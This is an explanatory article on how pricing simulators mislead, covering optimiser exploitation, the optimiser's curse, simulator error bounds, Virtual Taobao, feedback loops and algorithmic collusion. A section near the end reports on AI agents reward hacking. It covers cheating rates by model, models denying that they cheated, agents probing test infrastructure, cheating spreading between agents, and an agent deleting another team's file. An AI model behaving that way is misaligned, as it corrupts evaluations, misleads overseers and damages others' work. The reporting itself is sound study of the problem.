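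Most of the predictions in the table were too low, but *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, 2026) examined a much larger sample of 101 mergers in consumer packaged goods and found that the simulated price changes were typically larger than the real ones. One likely reason is that a standard simulation of a merger between two competing sellers always predicts a price rise unless the economist adds cost savings, while real mergers don't always raise prices. An earlier study of the same sector, *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman, 2023), put the average price effect between −0.6% and 1.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 to 7.5 percentage points. Regulators also block some of the mergers they expect to be worst, so those never enter the sample.

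The simulations still identified the mergers with large price changes better than simpler screening methods did. A pricing simulator might likewise be good at identifying the riskier of two price changes, even if it gets the size of both effects wrong.

Chiang and colleagues tried to improve the predictions by dropping the assumption that airlines charge competitive prices. They used a neural network to learn from past data how each airline's price depended on its costs, market shares and customers' price sensitivity. The network's median predicted price rise was 2.05%, and its mean squared error in post-merger prices was more than 80% lower than the standard model's. The improvement on the data used for fitting was only about 40%, so that comparison understated how much better the new model was. They caution that a theory-based model may do better when a merger would create a market unlike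 any in the data.

### How a live test can mislead

Even with random prices, a test can mislead if treated and untreated products share customers, as the shop's two flavours did. Suppose one company owns both drinks shops and raises the price by $1 in only the first. The first shop loses 30 sales and the second gains 10, so the test measures a difference of 40 sales, twice the 20 that each shop would lose if both prices rose by $1. If the company kept adjusting its price in small steps based on such tests, it would settle at about $4.67 and earn $284 per shop, rather than the $320 it could earn at $6.

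Johari and colleagues calculated the same kind of loss in a simulated marketplace. A firm that followed standard tests to the end would earn over 4% less than the best possible profit even when supply and demand were reasonably balanced, and 20% to 40% less in some very unbalanced markets. They also propose a correction for tests that treat exactly half the products. The effect of treated prices on untreated sales is then the same size as the effect of untreated prices on treated sales, so the seller can measure one and add it back twice. For the two shops, −40 + 2 × 10 gives the correct −20. The correction ignores half the data, which may make the estimate noisier.

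Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, measured interference on Airbnb by running two experiments at once, both of which raised the fees that some hosts paid. One assigned the higher fee listing by listing. The other assigned it to whole clusters of similar listings, so that guests comparing places to stay would mostly see the same fee. In the listing-by-listing experiment, the higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing. At least 19.76% of that was due to interference, so the real reduction was at most 0.277. The drawback is that assigning fees by cluster greatly reduces statistical power.

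Another option is to switch the whole market between prices over time, as the owner does with her weekly coin toss. Holtz and colleagues note that this works badly when customers take a long time to decide. An Airbnb guest may look at a listing during a cheap week and book it during an expensive one. Stockpiling causes a similar problem in the drinks shop.

Rivals can also react after the test has ended. Say the shop and its independent rival both charge $6, and the owner tries $5 for a few random weeks. The rival doesn't respond during the test, so she sells 110 drinks and her profit rises from $320 to $330. She makes the cut permanent, the rival matches it, and her profit falls to $300. ZipRecruiter's managers expected no response from competitors because the company was raising prices rather than starting a price war, but a three-week test could not have confirmed that.

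Customers' own reactions may take months. In the first experiment, 38% of ZipRecruiter subscribers who were charged $99 stayed for at least four months, compared with 25% of those charged $399. Dubé and Misra found that counting four months of revenue left the ranking of the tested prices much the same. When they instead assumed that a subscriber was as likely to renew each month as a new customer was to join, the best single price fell from $327 to $261. If prices are personalised, customers might also eventually learn which answers on the registration form produce a low price. Such delays are one reason to introduce a new price in stages, even after a successful test.

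### Stress tests inside the simulator

A seller that can't run a live test can instead change the simulator's assumptions and check whether a pricing strategy still does well. Shen and Jaillet did this in their 2026 hotel study, using a simulator fitted to 61,619 bookings. They trained two pricing agents under normal conditions, then scaled demand to between 0.5 and 1.5 times its normal level and varied the strength of competition.

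Two of the study's ten scenarios are the same unchanged baseline, so only eight test a real change. The agent with the choice model won five of those eight and did worse than the ordinary agent in two, by 3.9% when demand was 15% higher and by 9.6% when competition was 15% stronger.

The dollar figures are strange. With demand halved, the ordinary agent's average revenue fell from $11,502 to −$1,803, and with demand up by half it rose to $24,649. A real hotel with half as many customers would normally still take in some money, so the results may depend on how the simulator charges for cancellations. One of the five wins was only a smaller loss with demand halved. The results were also sensitive to small changes in customers' behaviour. When Shen and Jaillet added a mild curve to the way customers responded to price, the ordinary agent's average fell from $10,330 to $402.

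Shen and Jaillet state that these tests involved no live deployment or off-policy evaluation of logged data. Their results are evidence about which agent copes better with the changes they chose to simulate. Similarly, Huang and Wang's pricing test showed how their method performed in a market built on the method's own assumptions. In Dubé and Misra's second experiment, real customers decided the outcome, so it could have gone wrong for reasons nobody had thought of.

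Scaling demand can be especially reassuring for no good reason. If the drinks shop's owner multiplies the mistaken line by anything from 0.5 to 1.5, every predicted profit changes by the same proportion and the recommended price stays exactly where it was. She would learn more by varying the slope, which is what she is unsure about. Her options are to keep $5 or move to $6, and all three of these lines predict 110 sales at $4.50:

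| Slope | Predicted profit at $5 | Predicted profit at $6 |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | $312 | $368 |
| −20 | $300 | $320 |
| −28 | $288 | $272 |

The price rise is profitable with the first two slopes and loses money with the third. She can't tell from the table which slope is right, but because the result depends on it, the slope is worth measuring before she raises the price.

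## How a pricing agent exploits errors in the simulator

The mistaken line, Q = 164 − 12p, does the drinks shop's owner little harm while she uses it only to predict sales at $4 and $5. It becomes expensive when she has software search for the price with the highest predicted profit. On that line, predicted profit is

(p − 2)(164 − 12p)

which peaks at $7.83. The software predicts 70 sales and a profit of $408 a week, 48% more than the $275 she earns at $4.50. In reality she would sell about 43 drinks and earn $253, which is 8% less than she earns at $4.50.

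| Price | Predicted profit | True profit |
|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $232 | $240 |
| $4.50 | $275 | $275 |
| $5.00 | $312 | $300 |
| $6.00 | $368 | $320 |
| $7.83 | $408 | $253 |
| $10.00 | $352 | $0 |

Within the tested range, the profit prediction is never off by more than $12, but at $7.83 it is about $155 too high. The search chose that price because an optimiser maximises predicted profit, which is true profit plus the error. It will therefore move to a price with lower true profit whenever the error grows faster than true profit falls. The price it chooses need not have the largest error, which in this table is at $10.

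Simulator exploitation means choosing prices that score well because the simulator is wrong about them. It doesn't require intent, since a few lines of code that compare 801 prices will do it.

How much the error costs her depends heavily on its direction. If the owner had charged $4 in busy weeks and $5 in quiet ones, her records would have given the line Q = 236 − 28p. The software would recommend $5.21 and predict a profit of $289, but she would earn $308. That error makes high prices look worse than they are, so it keeps her near prices she has already charged and costs her only $12 a week compared with the best price. A retailer with thousands of products will have errors of both kinds, and its optimiser will make the largest price changes where the simulator is too optimistic.

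Collecting sales data at random prices doesn't stop an agent from exploiting the simulator's errors. The constant-elasticity curve perfectly fitted the sales the owner made at prices chosen by coin toss, but the profit it predicts keeps rising with price. If she let the software consider prices up to $20, it would choose $20 and predict a profit of $580, although nobody buys a drink at $10 or more. Several of the learning agents in the giftware simulator exploited its demand model in the same way.

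### Average error and exploitable error

Developers usually fit a simulator by minimising its average error on past records. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that this is the wrong target, because an agent's real performance depends on the errors in the situations it seeks out. They propose choosing the simulator that solves

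min over simulators M̂ of max over policies π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|

where V_π(M) is what a pricing policy π earns in the real market and V_π(M̂) is what it earns in the simulator. A simulator's score is therefore its largest error about any policy the agent might choose.

If a policy is a fixed price between $2 and $10, the mistaken line scores $352, from its error at $10, and the true line scores zero. The owner's backtest still rated the mistaken line as better.

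Nobody can calculate the score without knowing real profits at untried prices. Dann and colleagues therefore search for the policies most likely to expose an error and collect real data using those policies. In control tasks, their approach reduced prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in simulation performed nearly as well as the best possible ones. To collect such data, a shop would have to charge real customers the prices at which it suspects the simulator is wrong.

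### The optimiser's curse

Confounding biased the shop's line in one direction, but an optimiser will overestimate what its chosen price will earn even when the errors are random. Suppose ten prices would each earn exactly $300 a week, and the simulator's estimate for each has an independent error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $10. The highest of the ten estimates will be about $315 on average. The optimiser picks that price, so the seller should expect to earn about $15 less than predicted. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

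The overestimate grows with the number of options, but slowly:

| Equally good prices | Average overestimate of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 3 | $8 |
| 10 | $15 |
| 30 | $20 |
| 100 | $25 |
| 1,000 | $32 |

These figures assume normally distributed errors. With n options and a standard deviation of σ, the average can't exceed σ√(2 ln n).

If several prices are equally good, a seller loses nothing by choosing one over another, but the chosen price earns less than predicted. When some prices are better than others, the overestimate is smaller, but a wrong choice costs money. Smith and Winkler calculated these effects for three options. If each option is one standard deviation better than the next, the optimiser finds the best one 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54 standard deviations. If the gap is two standard deviations, it finds the best one 92% of the time and the overestimate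 falls to 0.21. A simulation error made the overestimates in the original article much smaller, including 0.22 instead of 0.54, as Smith and Winkler explained in their 2007 correction.

These overestimates add up when a seller has many products. If a seller has ten products with 20 equally good prices each, and the same $10 error, the optimiser overrates the profit from each product's chosen price by about $19 on average, and total profit by about $187. If the seller picked the ten prices at random instead, the total error would average zero, with a standard deviation of about $32.

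An optimiser also tends to overrate the prices the seller knows least about. Say two prices are equally good, but the estimate for the familiar one has a standard error of $10 and the estimate for the untried one has a standard error of $40. Each looks better half the time. When the optimiser picks the familiar price, it has overrated it by about $2 on average, compared with about $31 when it picks the untried one.

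In a simulator with a demand curve, the errors at neighbouring prices are related because they all come from the same fitted line, so testing 801 prices doesn't give the optimiser 801 independent chances to find an overestimate. But the optimiser's curse still makes the predicted profit at the chosen price too high on average. If the owner charges $4 and $5 for 26 random weeks each, the standard error of her estimated slope is about 4. Suppose the true slope is −20 and she is equally likely to estimate −16 or −24, with sales at $4.50 correctly estimated at 110 in both cases. The first slope leads her to charge $6.69 and predict a profit of $352, and the second leads her to charge $5.54 and predict $301. Her average prediction is $326, but she would actually earn $311 or $316, an average of $313.

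More data would fix that error but not the original one. François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues (2018) explain in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the error from having too few records disappears as records accumulate, while the error from a wrong assumption remains even with unlimited data. Confounding and a badly shaped demand curve both cause errors that remain. To reduce the random error, Smith and Winkler suggest pulling each estimate towards what the seller would have expected beforehand, and moving the least reliable estimates furthest.

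### Errors that build up over simulated weeks

A simulator that predicts many weeks ahead uses each week's predicted results as the starting point for the next, so small errors can become large ones. Suppose a shop has 100 regular customers and charges a price that drives 2% of its regulars away for good each week, but the simulator assumes 1%. After one week the simulator predicts 99 regulars when there are 98, a difference too small for a weekly sales check to detect. After a year it predicts 59 when there are 35.

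An agent that plans ahead can also steer the simulated market into situations that the simulator predicts wrongly. Suppose the designers assumed that, after a week at $8, customers would see $6 as a bargain and buy 40 extra drinks, but real customers buy no more than usual. Software that maximises one week's profit at a time never finds this error, because a week at $8 earns only $240, compared with $320 at $6. A learning agent that tries sequences of prices can find that, in the simulator, alternating between $8 and $6 earns $240 one week and $480 the next, an average of $360. The real average would be $280, which is $40 a week less than charging $6 every week.

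The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, puts a limit on how far such errors can go. It assumes that the reward in each period lies between 0 and 1, which for the shop could be weekly profit divided by the largest possible weekly profit. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original version as

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

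V is the total reward a policy earns in the real market, and V̂ is the total it earns in the simulator. The discount factor γ is the value of a dollar next week relative to a dollar now. ε_R is the simulator's largest error in expected reward for a single week. ε_T is its largest total error, summed over all states, in the probabilities of next week's market state.

Suppose γ is 0.98, so the highest possible total is 1 / 0.02 = 50. Suppose also that the simulator's weekly rewards are wrong by at most 0.01 and that it misplaces at most 1% of the probability. Then ε_T is 0.02, because the 1% is missing from one state and surplus in another. The first term, from reward errors, is 0.5, and the second, from misplaced probability, is 24.5. Errors of 1% a week therefore allow a total error of up to 25, half the highest possible total. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes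 that the error from misplaced probability grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), which here is 50 weeks.

Lobel and Parr showed that the original bound is too pessimistic, because it effectively lets the same probability go astray more than once. Their version is

|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

which gives 16.8 in this example, or about a third of the maximum. No better bound is possible, since they also constructed a pair of markets that differ by exactly this much. In one, a seller stays in a good state for ever. In the other, it has a small chance each period of dropping permanently into a state that earns nothing. A shop whose simulator ignores a 1% weekly risk of losing its customers for good would be in much the same position.

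The bound covers one policy in two markets. A seller cares more about how much it loses by using the policy that scores best in the simulator instead of the one that is best in the real market. That loss can be up to twice the bound, because the simulator may overestimate the first policy and underestimate the second. In the example, the seller could lose about two-thirds of the maximum.

The lemma guarantees that if the simulator's errors are small everywhere, including at prices nobody has charged, no agent can gain much by exploiting them, however hard it searches. A backtest gives only the average error at the prices in the records, so it can't supply the bounds ε_R and ε_T.

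Other versions of the lemma make weaker assumptions but still depend on the agent's choices. The one in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) weights each error by how often the policy reaches that situation in the simulator. Errors in situations the agent never reaches therefore don't count, but the weights change as soon as it learns a new policy. The version in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. For markets without randomness, *On Training in Imagination* (2026) derives a bound that also depends on how sharply the policy reacts. An agent that changes its price a lot when simulated stock is slightly wrong will make the next week's error bigger.

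### Virtual Taobao

The best-known field case comes from Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, and concerns the ranking of search results rather than prices. In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to train Taobao's search engine. The method needs far more trial and error than the company could practically run on real shoppers, so they built a simulated marketplace and trained the engine there.

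The researchers first ran a random ranking policy on part of Taobao's real traffic and collected about 400 million records. A customer arrives with a search request, the engine ranks the products and shows a page, and the customer buys something, turns to the next page or leaves. The engine's action is a list of numbers that determines the ranking, and the engine receives a reward of 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise.

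The simulator has two learned parts. The first, a generative adversarial network (GAN), creates customers and their requests. In a GAN, one neural network produces artificial examples while a second learns to tell them from real ones. A standard GAN mostly produced the most common types of customer, so the researchers added two terms to the training objective, one to reward variety and another to keep the mix of customer types close to the real one.

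The second part learns how customers behave once they see a page. Copying the recorded behaviour would be risky, because those customers were responding to one particular engine, which the researchers wanted to change. They therefore trained a simulated customer and a simulated engine together, rewarding them when a third model couldn't distinguish their interactions from real ones.

A million generated customers had a mix of search categories and spending power similar to that of real Taobao customers, and the share of pages that led to a purchase varied by customer type and time of day much as it did on the real site.

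Shi, Yu and colleagues found that TRPO, a powerful learning algorithm, could easily train an engine that did well in the Virtual Taobao simulator and poorly on the real site. The simulator was more accurate for policies that resembled the historical one, but such policies offered little improvement. Since the historical data came from a random policy, confounding can't have caused this gap. But the agent could still choose actions far larger than most of those in the records, and the simulator had little data on them.

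The researchers' remedy was to reduce the reward for unusually large actions:

r′ = r / (1 + ρ × max(‖a‖ − μ, 0))

Here r is the original reward, ‖a‖ is the size of the action, μ is the threshold below which there is no penalty, and ρ sets how severe the penalty is. They used ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01, so a purchase after an action of size 0.51 scored 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. Such penalties are one of several safeguards against unreliable simulators. This one uses an action's size as a rough measure of how unfamiliar it is. That would make less sense for prices, since an unusually low price can be as unfamiliar as a high one.

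On the live site, the engine trained with the penalty always beat the one trained without it on both the number of products sold and their total value. This shows that the penalty helped, but not how far the unpenalised engine's real results fell below its simulated ones.

The penalised engine, which was trained in the simulator, also beat two engines trained directly on the records by supervised learning. One imitated the rankings that had led to purchases, and the other also learned to avoid rankings that hadn't. With the penalised engine, 10.1% of page views led to a purchase, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for the other two, and revenue was more than 2% higher. The simulator was therefore useful despite its errors, once the researchers had limited how far the agent could stray from familiar actions.

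They also tested how long a simulator stays useful. They trained an engine in a simulator built from one day's data, then ran it in simulators built from data collected a day, a week and a month later. Its advantage over a random engine shrank over time. An engine trained in a simpler simulator, which only copied customers' recorded behaviour, lost its advantage faster and performed worse than the random engine after a month.

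### Evidence from pricing

Virtual Taobao didn't model product prices, so it can't show how large the gap between simulated and real profit would be for a pricing agent. Few sellers would agree to measure the gap directly, because they would have to train an agent in a simulator, let it set real prices without limits, and compare the two profits.

The ZipRecruiter experiment came closest, since an optimiser chose its personalised prices. Those prices earned slightly more than predicted, with no sign of the optimiser's curse. But the demand model was trained on data from random prices, and a cap set by managers kept the recommendations fairly close to the tested range. The experiment is therefore good evidence only that a seller can optimise safely near prices it has tested.

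Shen and Jaillet's hotel study measured the revenue lost by using an incorrect model of customer choice, but its "real" customers were also simulated. The agent used the model only as a source of predictions, so an agent trained entirely inside the model might have lost more.

### Faults in the software

The errors so far were all about customers. A simulator can also contain programming faults that let the agent do things no real seller could. Such a fault, for example a missing stock limit, would disappear if the program worked exactly as its designers intended, whereas the mistaken demand line would remain.

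If the shop can get only 70 drinks a week, for example, a simulator that leaves out this limit would still recommend $6, and the shop would earn $35 a week less than it could at $6.50.

Errors in how the simulator handles returns can be much worse. Suppose the simulated supplier charges $2 a drink, or $1.80 for orders above 500, and the simulator refunds $2 for every unsold drink. An agent could order 10,000 drinks for $18,000, sell 80 of them at $6, and return the other 9,920 for $19,840. It would make $2,320 a week, more than seven times what the shop can really earn. If the real supplier accepts no returns, the same order would lose $17,520 in the first week.

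A backtest is unlikely to reveal this fault, because no past manager ordered 10,000 drinks. But a developer can find it without customer data, by checking that sales never exceed stock and that buying and returning a drink never makes money. Correcting the code removes the fault permanently. Errors about customers are harder to remove, because the only way to find out how customers respond to an untried price is to charge it.

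A numerical optimiser will exploit any error it finds that raises its score, whether the error is in the simulator's customer model or in its software. A language-model agent may be able to recognise that a free refund is a mistake and decide whether to use it. If it has access to the simulator's files, it may also be able to read the hidden demand formula or change the score.

### How often AI agents exploit faults in tests

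In AI research, reward hacking means getting a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. The best current comparison of how often models do this is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

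Faisal (2026) lists more of the results in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The individual figures are imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, but that can't explain the gap between the best and worst models. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

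None of these rates is an estimate of how often an agent would exploit a pricing simulator, because the tests cover shortcuts that the evaluators regard as cheating, while a pricing agent may have no way of knowing that a generous refund is a fault in the simulator. The rates also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most would not admit it when asked. CyberScoop reports that the more capable models in those tests were not more likely to cheat, and that the researchers attributed the cheating to how developers had trained the models.

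Cheating can also greatly inflate a test score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. Telling them in detail what they must not do, and that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the stricter prompts. Some of the remaining cheating moved from searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure.

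Instructions like these might discourage a pricing agent from using a refund fault that it recognises. They would not prevent the $7.83 recommendation, because an agent that trusts the simulator would be following its instructions when it chose that price.

Agents can also learn shortcuts from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated too. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. If a retailer's pricing agents share a log of their simulator runs, the refund trick could therefore spread from one agent to the rest, even after someone has marked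 the first run as invalid.

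## Retraining the simulator on prices it recommended

At $7.83 the drinks shop sells about 43 drinks a week instead of the predicted 70, so the owner will probably refit her simulator. Refitting creates a loop in which the simulator recommends a price, the shop charges it, and the resulting sales become data for the next version. The new data can correct the simulator's errors, but it can also confirm them, because it covers only prices the simulator recommended.

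### A wrong slope that looks right

Suppose she refits once a month. A month of sales at one price is enough to estimate the level of demand but not its slope, so she updates the level and keeps the slope of −12. If she charged p last month, average weekly sales were 200 − 20p, and the new level is

200 − 20p + 12p = 200 − 8p

On a line Q = a − 12p, profit is highest at a/24 + 1, so

next price = (200 − 8p)/24 + 1 = 9.33 − p/3

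Leaving out random noise, the loop runs like this:

| Month | Price | Predicted sales | Actual sales | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.83 | 70 | 43 | $253 |
| 2 | $6.72 | 57 | 66 | $310 |
| 3 | $7.09 | 61 | 58 | $296 |
| 4 | $6.97 | 60 | 61 | $301 |
| Eventually | $7.00 | 60 | 60 | $300 |

Retraining raised profit from $253 to $300 a week. But the price settles at $7, where the simulator correctly predicts 60 sales, so a backtest on recent months shows no error. The best price is still $6, which would earn a profit of $320. The simulator predicts 72 sales and a profit of $288 at that price, so the cut appears to lower the owner's weekly profit by $12 when it would raise it by $20.

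With any other fixed slope −b, the price that refitting leaves unchanged is (200 + 2b)/(20 + b). A slope of −28 would lead her to $5.33 and a profit of $311. With a slope of −6, the price would never settle, because each swing would be about 17% larger than the one before. With the correct slope of −20, a single refit would take her to $6. *On Dynamic Pricing with Covariates* (2021) makes the general point that a seller that already knows the price coefficient can learn the rest of the demand model without price experiments, because its prices don't affect how fast it learns.

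The owner's records did contain a clue, since the price fell by $1.11 between the first two months and sales rose by 22 drinks, or about 20 per dollar. But if sales vary by 15 drinks from week to week, a slope estimated from those two months has a standard error of nearly 10 drinks per dollar. The later price changes of 37, 12 and 4 cents add very little information.

### The spiral-down effect in airline booking

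The shop's loop stopped at a mediocre price. Airlines can do much worse, as Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, showed. An airline that sells full-fare and discount tickets has to decide how many seats to protect, meaning to hold back from discount buyers. The standard method, Littlewood's rule, protects ℓ seats, where

P(full-fare demand ≤ ℓ) = 1 − discount fare / full fare

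If the fares are $100 and $70, the right-hand side is 0.3. The airline keeps protecting seats as long as each has at least a 70% chance of selling at full fare.

An early account of the work, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), gives an example with 100 seats and fares in this ratio. The airline expects about 75 discount customers, followed by about 75 full-fare customers, so it protects 70 seats for full-fare customers. In reality, about 50 customers will buy only a discount ticket and 50 will buy only a full-fare one. The other 50 will buy either, but take the discount if it is available. The airline should protect 95 seats, because the flexible customers will pay full fare once the discounts are gone. Protecting 70 seats brings in about $9,100, compared with about $9,650 for protecting 95.

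The wrong model already loses the airline some revenue, and the loss grows much larger when the airline re-estimates full-fare demand from its own full-fare sales. Those sales almost never exceed the number of protected seats, so the updating procedure keeps lowering that number. The airline then sells more discount tickets, some to people who would have paid full fare, and records even fewer full-fare sales. In ten simulated histories, the protection level fell from 100 seats to zero, the worst possible value, at which revenue is a little over $7,000.

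Like a shop that runs out of stock, the airline would benefit from counting the customers it turned away. But the count would still leave out flexible customers who had already bought a discount ticket. The number of these customers depends on the airline's own decisions, while Littlewood's rule treats full-fare demand as independent of those decisions.

### When a seller stops learning

The shop's owner fixed her slope in advance, but a seller that updates its beliefs can also get stuck. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2012) studies a seller that knows one of two demand curves is true, but not which. The seller offers prices to customers one at a time, updates the probability of each curve after every sale or refusal, and always charges the price that currently looks best. Its prices may converge to the best price, or to one at which both curves predict the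 same sales. Economists call the second outcome incomplete learning.

For example, say the owner is choosing between the true line, Q = 200 − 20p, and a false one, Q = 130 − 10p. The first has its best price at $6 and the second at $7.50. If she gives the true line a 20% probability, her average prediction is

0.2 × (200 − 20p) + 0.8 × (130 − 10p) = 144 − 12p

This is the line her retrained simulator ended up with, and its best price is $7. Both candidate lines predict 60 sales there, so selling 60 drinks week after week doesn't change her mind. Harrison and colleagues suggest avoiding the uninformative price. At $6, the lines predict 80 and 70 sales, so she would eventually find out which is right.

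Refitting a whole line has a similar weakness. According to *LEGO*, a paper on learning to price in competition, den Boer and Zwart proved in 2014 that a single seller who always charges the best-looking price can fail to reach the best one. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, write the error in the fitted slope that comes from random demand as

slope error = Σ(pₜ − p̄)εₜ / Σ(pₜ − p̄)²

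where pₜ is the price in week t, p̄ is the average price and εₜ is that week's random demand. The denominator is the total price variation in the seller's records. The error disappears only if that total keeps growing. Once a seller is satisfied with its price, the variation dries up and whatever error remains becomes permanent.

Prices sometimes keep changing for other reasons. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) cites a later result by den Boer and Zwart for sellers with limited stock and repeated selling seasons. The best price for these sellers changes as stock runs down, and this variation is enough for a slightly modified version of the policy to learn. *Learning to bid and bundle* also finds the same problem in advertising, where an agent that stops bidding for adverts gets no clicks and learns nothing more about them. A single positive bid can be enough to restart learning.

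### What deliberate price variation costs

The owner can move away from $7 by tossing a coin each week to choose between $6.50 and $7.50, which also avoids confounding. The two prices earn $315 and $275 a week, an average of $295, so the experiment costs $5 a week compared with staying at $7.

In general, varying the price by d dollars either way costs 20d² a week, and after n weeks the slope has a standard error of 15/(d√n). Combining the two gives

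total cost = 4,500 / (standard error)²

The size of the variation doesn't appear in this formula. To reduce the standard error to 3, she could vary the price by 50 cents for 100 weeks or by $1 for 25 weeks, and either would cost $500. That would probably be enough to reject a slope of −12 if the true slope is −20. Moving to $6 would then earn her $20 more a week and repay the $500 in 25 weeks.

A seller that expects to be in business for years should keep experimenting with its price, but less and less. Wu and Zeevi credit den Boer and Zwart, and separately Keskin and Zeevi, with showing that total price variation should grow in proportion to the square root of time. Let J be the total variation so far. An error in the estimated slope leads to a price error of similar relative size. The weekly profit lost is proportional to the square of that error, so it falls roughly as 1/J. If J grows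 like √n over n weeks, the total losses from pricing errors and from experimenting both grow in proportion to √n, so the average loss per week falls towards zero. A shop that began by varying its price by 50 cents would vary it by about 16 cents in week 100.

This approach can also work when the model's demand curve has the wrong shape. *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing* (Besbes and Zeevi, 2012) examines how much revenue a seller loses by refitting a simple model that differs greatly from true demand. According to LEGO's summary, the seller does not necessarily lose much, provided that each refit moves the price in the direction that increases revenue. A straight line fitted to fresh experiments near the current price can do that even when it would be badly wrong at distant prices.

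### Two sellers that leave each other out

Many sellers use demand models that ignore rivals, and some researchers had hoped this was harmless because the sales data already reflected competition. In *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) tested this idea on two sellers that each refit a demand line to their own prices and sales, and found that the outcome depended on what the sellers already knew.

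In the example of the two drinks shops, each shop's sales are Q = 200 − 30p + 10r, where p is its own price and r is the other shop's, but each fits a line that uses only p.

| Each shop already knows | Each shop refits | Both prices settle at |
|---|---|---|
| The slope, −30 | The level | $5.20, the competitive price |
| The level, 200 | The slope | $6.00, the monopoly price |
| Neither | Both | A price that depends on the starting prices |

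In the first row, the fitted level is 200 + 10r, so the model accounts for the rival's current price even though that price isn't one of its inputs. Each shop charges its best response, and both prices settle at $5.20. In the second row, both shops charge the same price and each sells 200 − 20p, so each concludes that raising its price by a dollar loses 20 drinks, when it would lose 30 if the other shop kept its price fixed. At $6, either shop could raise its profit from $320 to $333 by cutting its price to $5.33, but its model predicts that profit is highest at $6. LEGO points out that this result requires the two sellers to be alike, and that sellers rarely know the level of demand in advance.

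When a shop knows neither number, the slope it fits is

fitted slope = −30 + 10 × Cov(p, r) / Var(p)

The confounding formula applies here too, with the rival's price as the hidden influence. If the two prices vary independently, the slope is correct and the shops reach $5.20. If they always move together, the slope is −20 and the shops reach $6. This can happen without either shop watching or copying the other, as long as their price changes happen to coincide.

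### Correlated experiments and the role of noise

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, showed how such a coincidence can arise by itself. They simulated two sellers with no costs, a competitive price of $0.40 and a monopoly price of $0.80. Each used an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which in its basic version charges the price with the highest value of

average profit at that price + √(2 ln t / n)

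Here t is the current period and n is the number of times the seller has tried that price. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried prices. A monopolist using this algorithm will find its best price, but each of these sellers treated the effect of its rival's price as random noise.

The researchers let the algorithms choose among 91 prices for 2 million periods and varied the random error in the profit each seller observed. The true profit was around 20 cents a period.

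| Random error in profit | Median price | Runs with prices within a cent of each other |
|---|---|---|
| up to $10 either way | $0.47 | 3% |
| up to $2.50 | $0.48 | 7% |
| up to $1 | $0.64 | 25% |
| up to 40 cents | $0.70 | 54% |
| up to 10 cents | $0.75 | 69% |

If both sellers charge $0.75, each earns about 98% of the extra profit that monopoly prices would bring.

Hansen and colleagues proved the extreme case, with no noise and only two prices. Suppose the drinks shops can charge only $5.20 or $6. Whatever the other does, a shop earns more at $5.20. Each algorithm tries both prices once in the first two weeks. If the shops choose the same price each week, both record $307 at $5.20 and $320 at $6. If they choose opposite prices, both record $333 at $5.20 and $288 at $6. Either way, the two algorithms have identical records, so they choose the same price every week after that. Each shop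 then earns $320 in a week at $6 and $307 in a week at $5.20, so the share of weeks at $5.20 shrinks towards zero.

Noise prevents this by giving the two sellers different records, so they try prices at different times and discover that undercutting is profitable. Noise would slow a single seller's learning, but it keeps prices competitive between these two. Random experiments have the same effect. When both algorithms instead picked a random price 1% of the time and otherwise charged the one with the best average profit, the median price was $0.41 or $0.42 at every noise level.

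The simulation's timescale is a weakness, because 2 million periods would take 57 years at one price change every 15 minutes. The proof also depends on two identical sellers using the same algorithm and changing prices at the same time.

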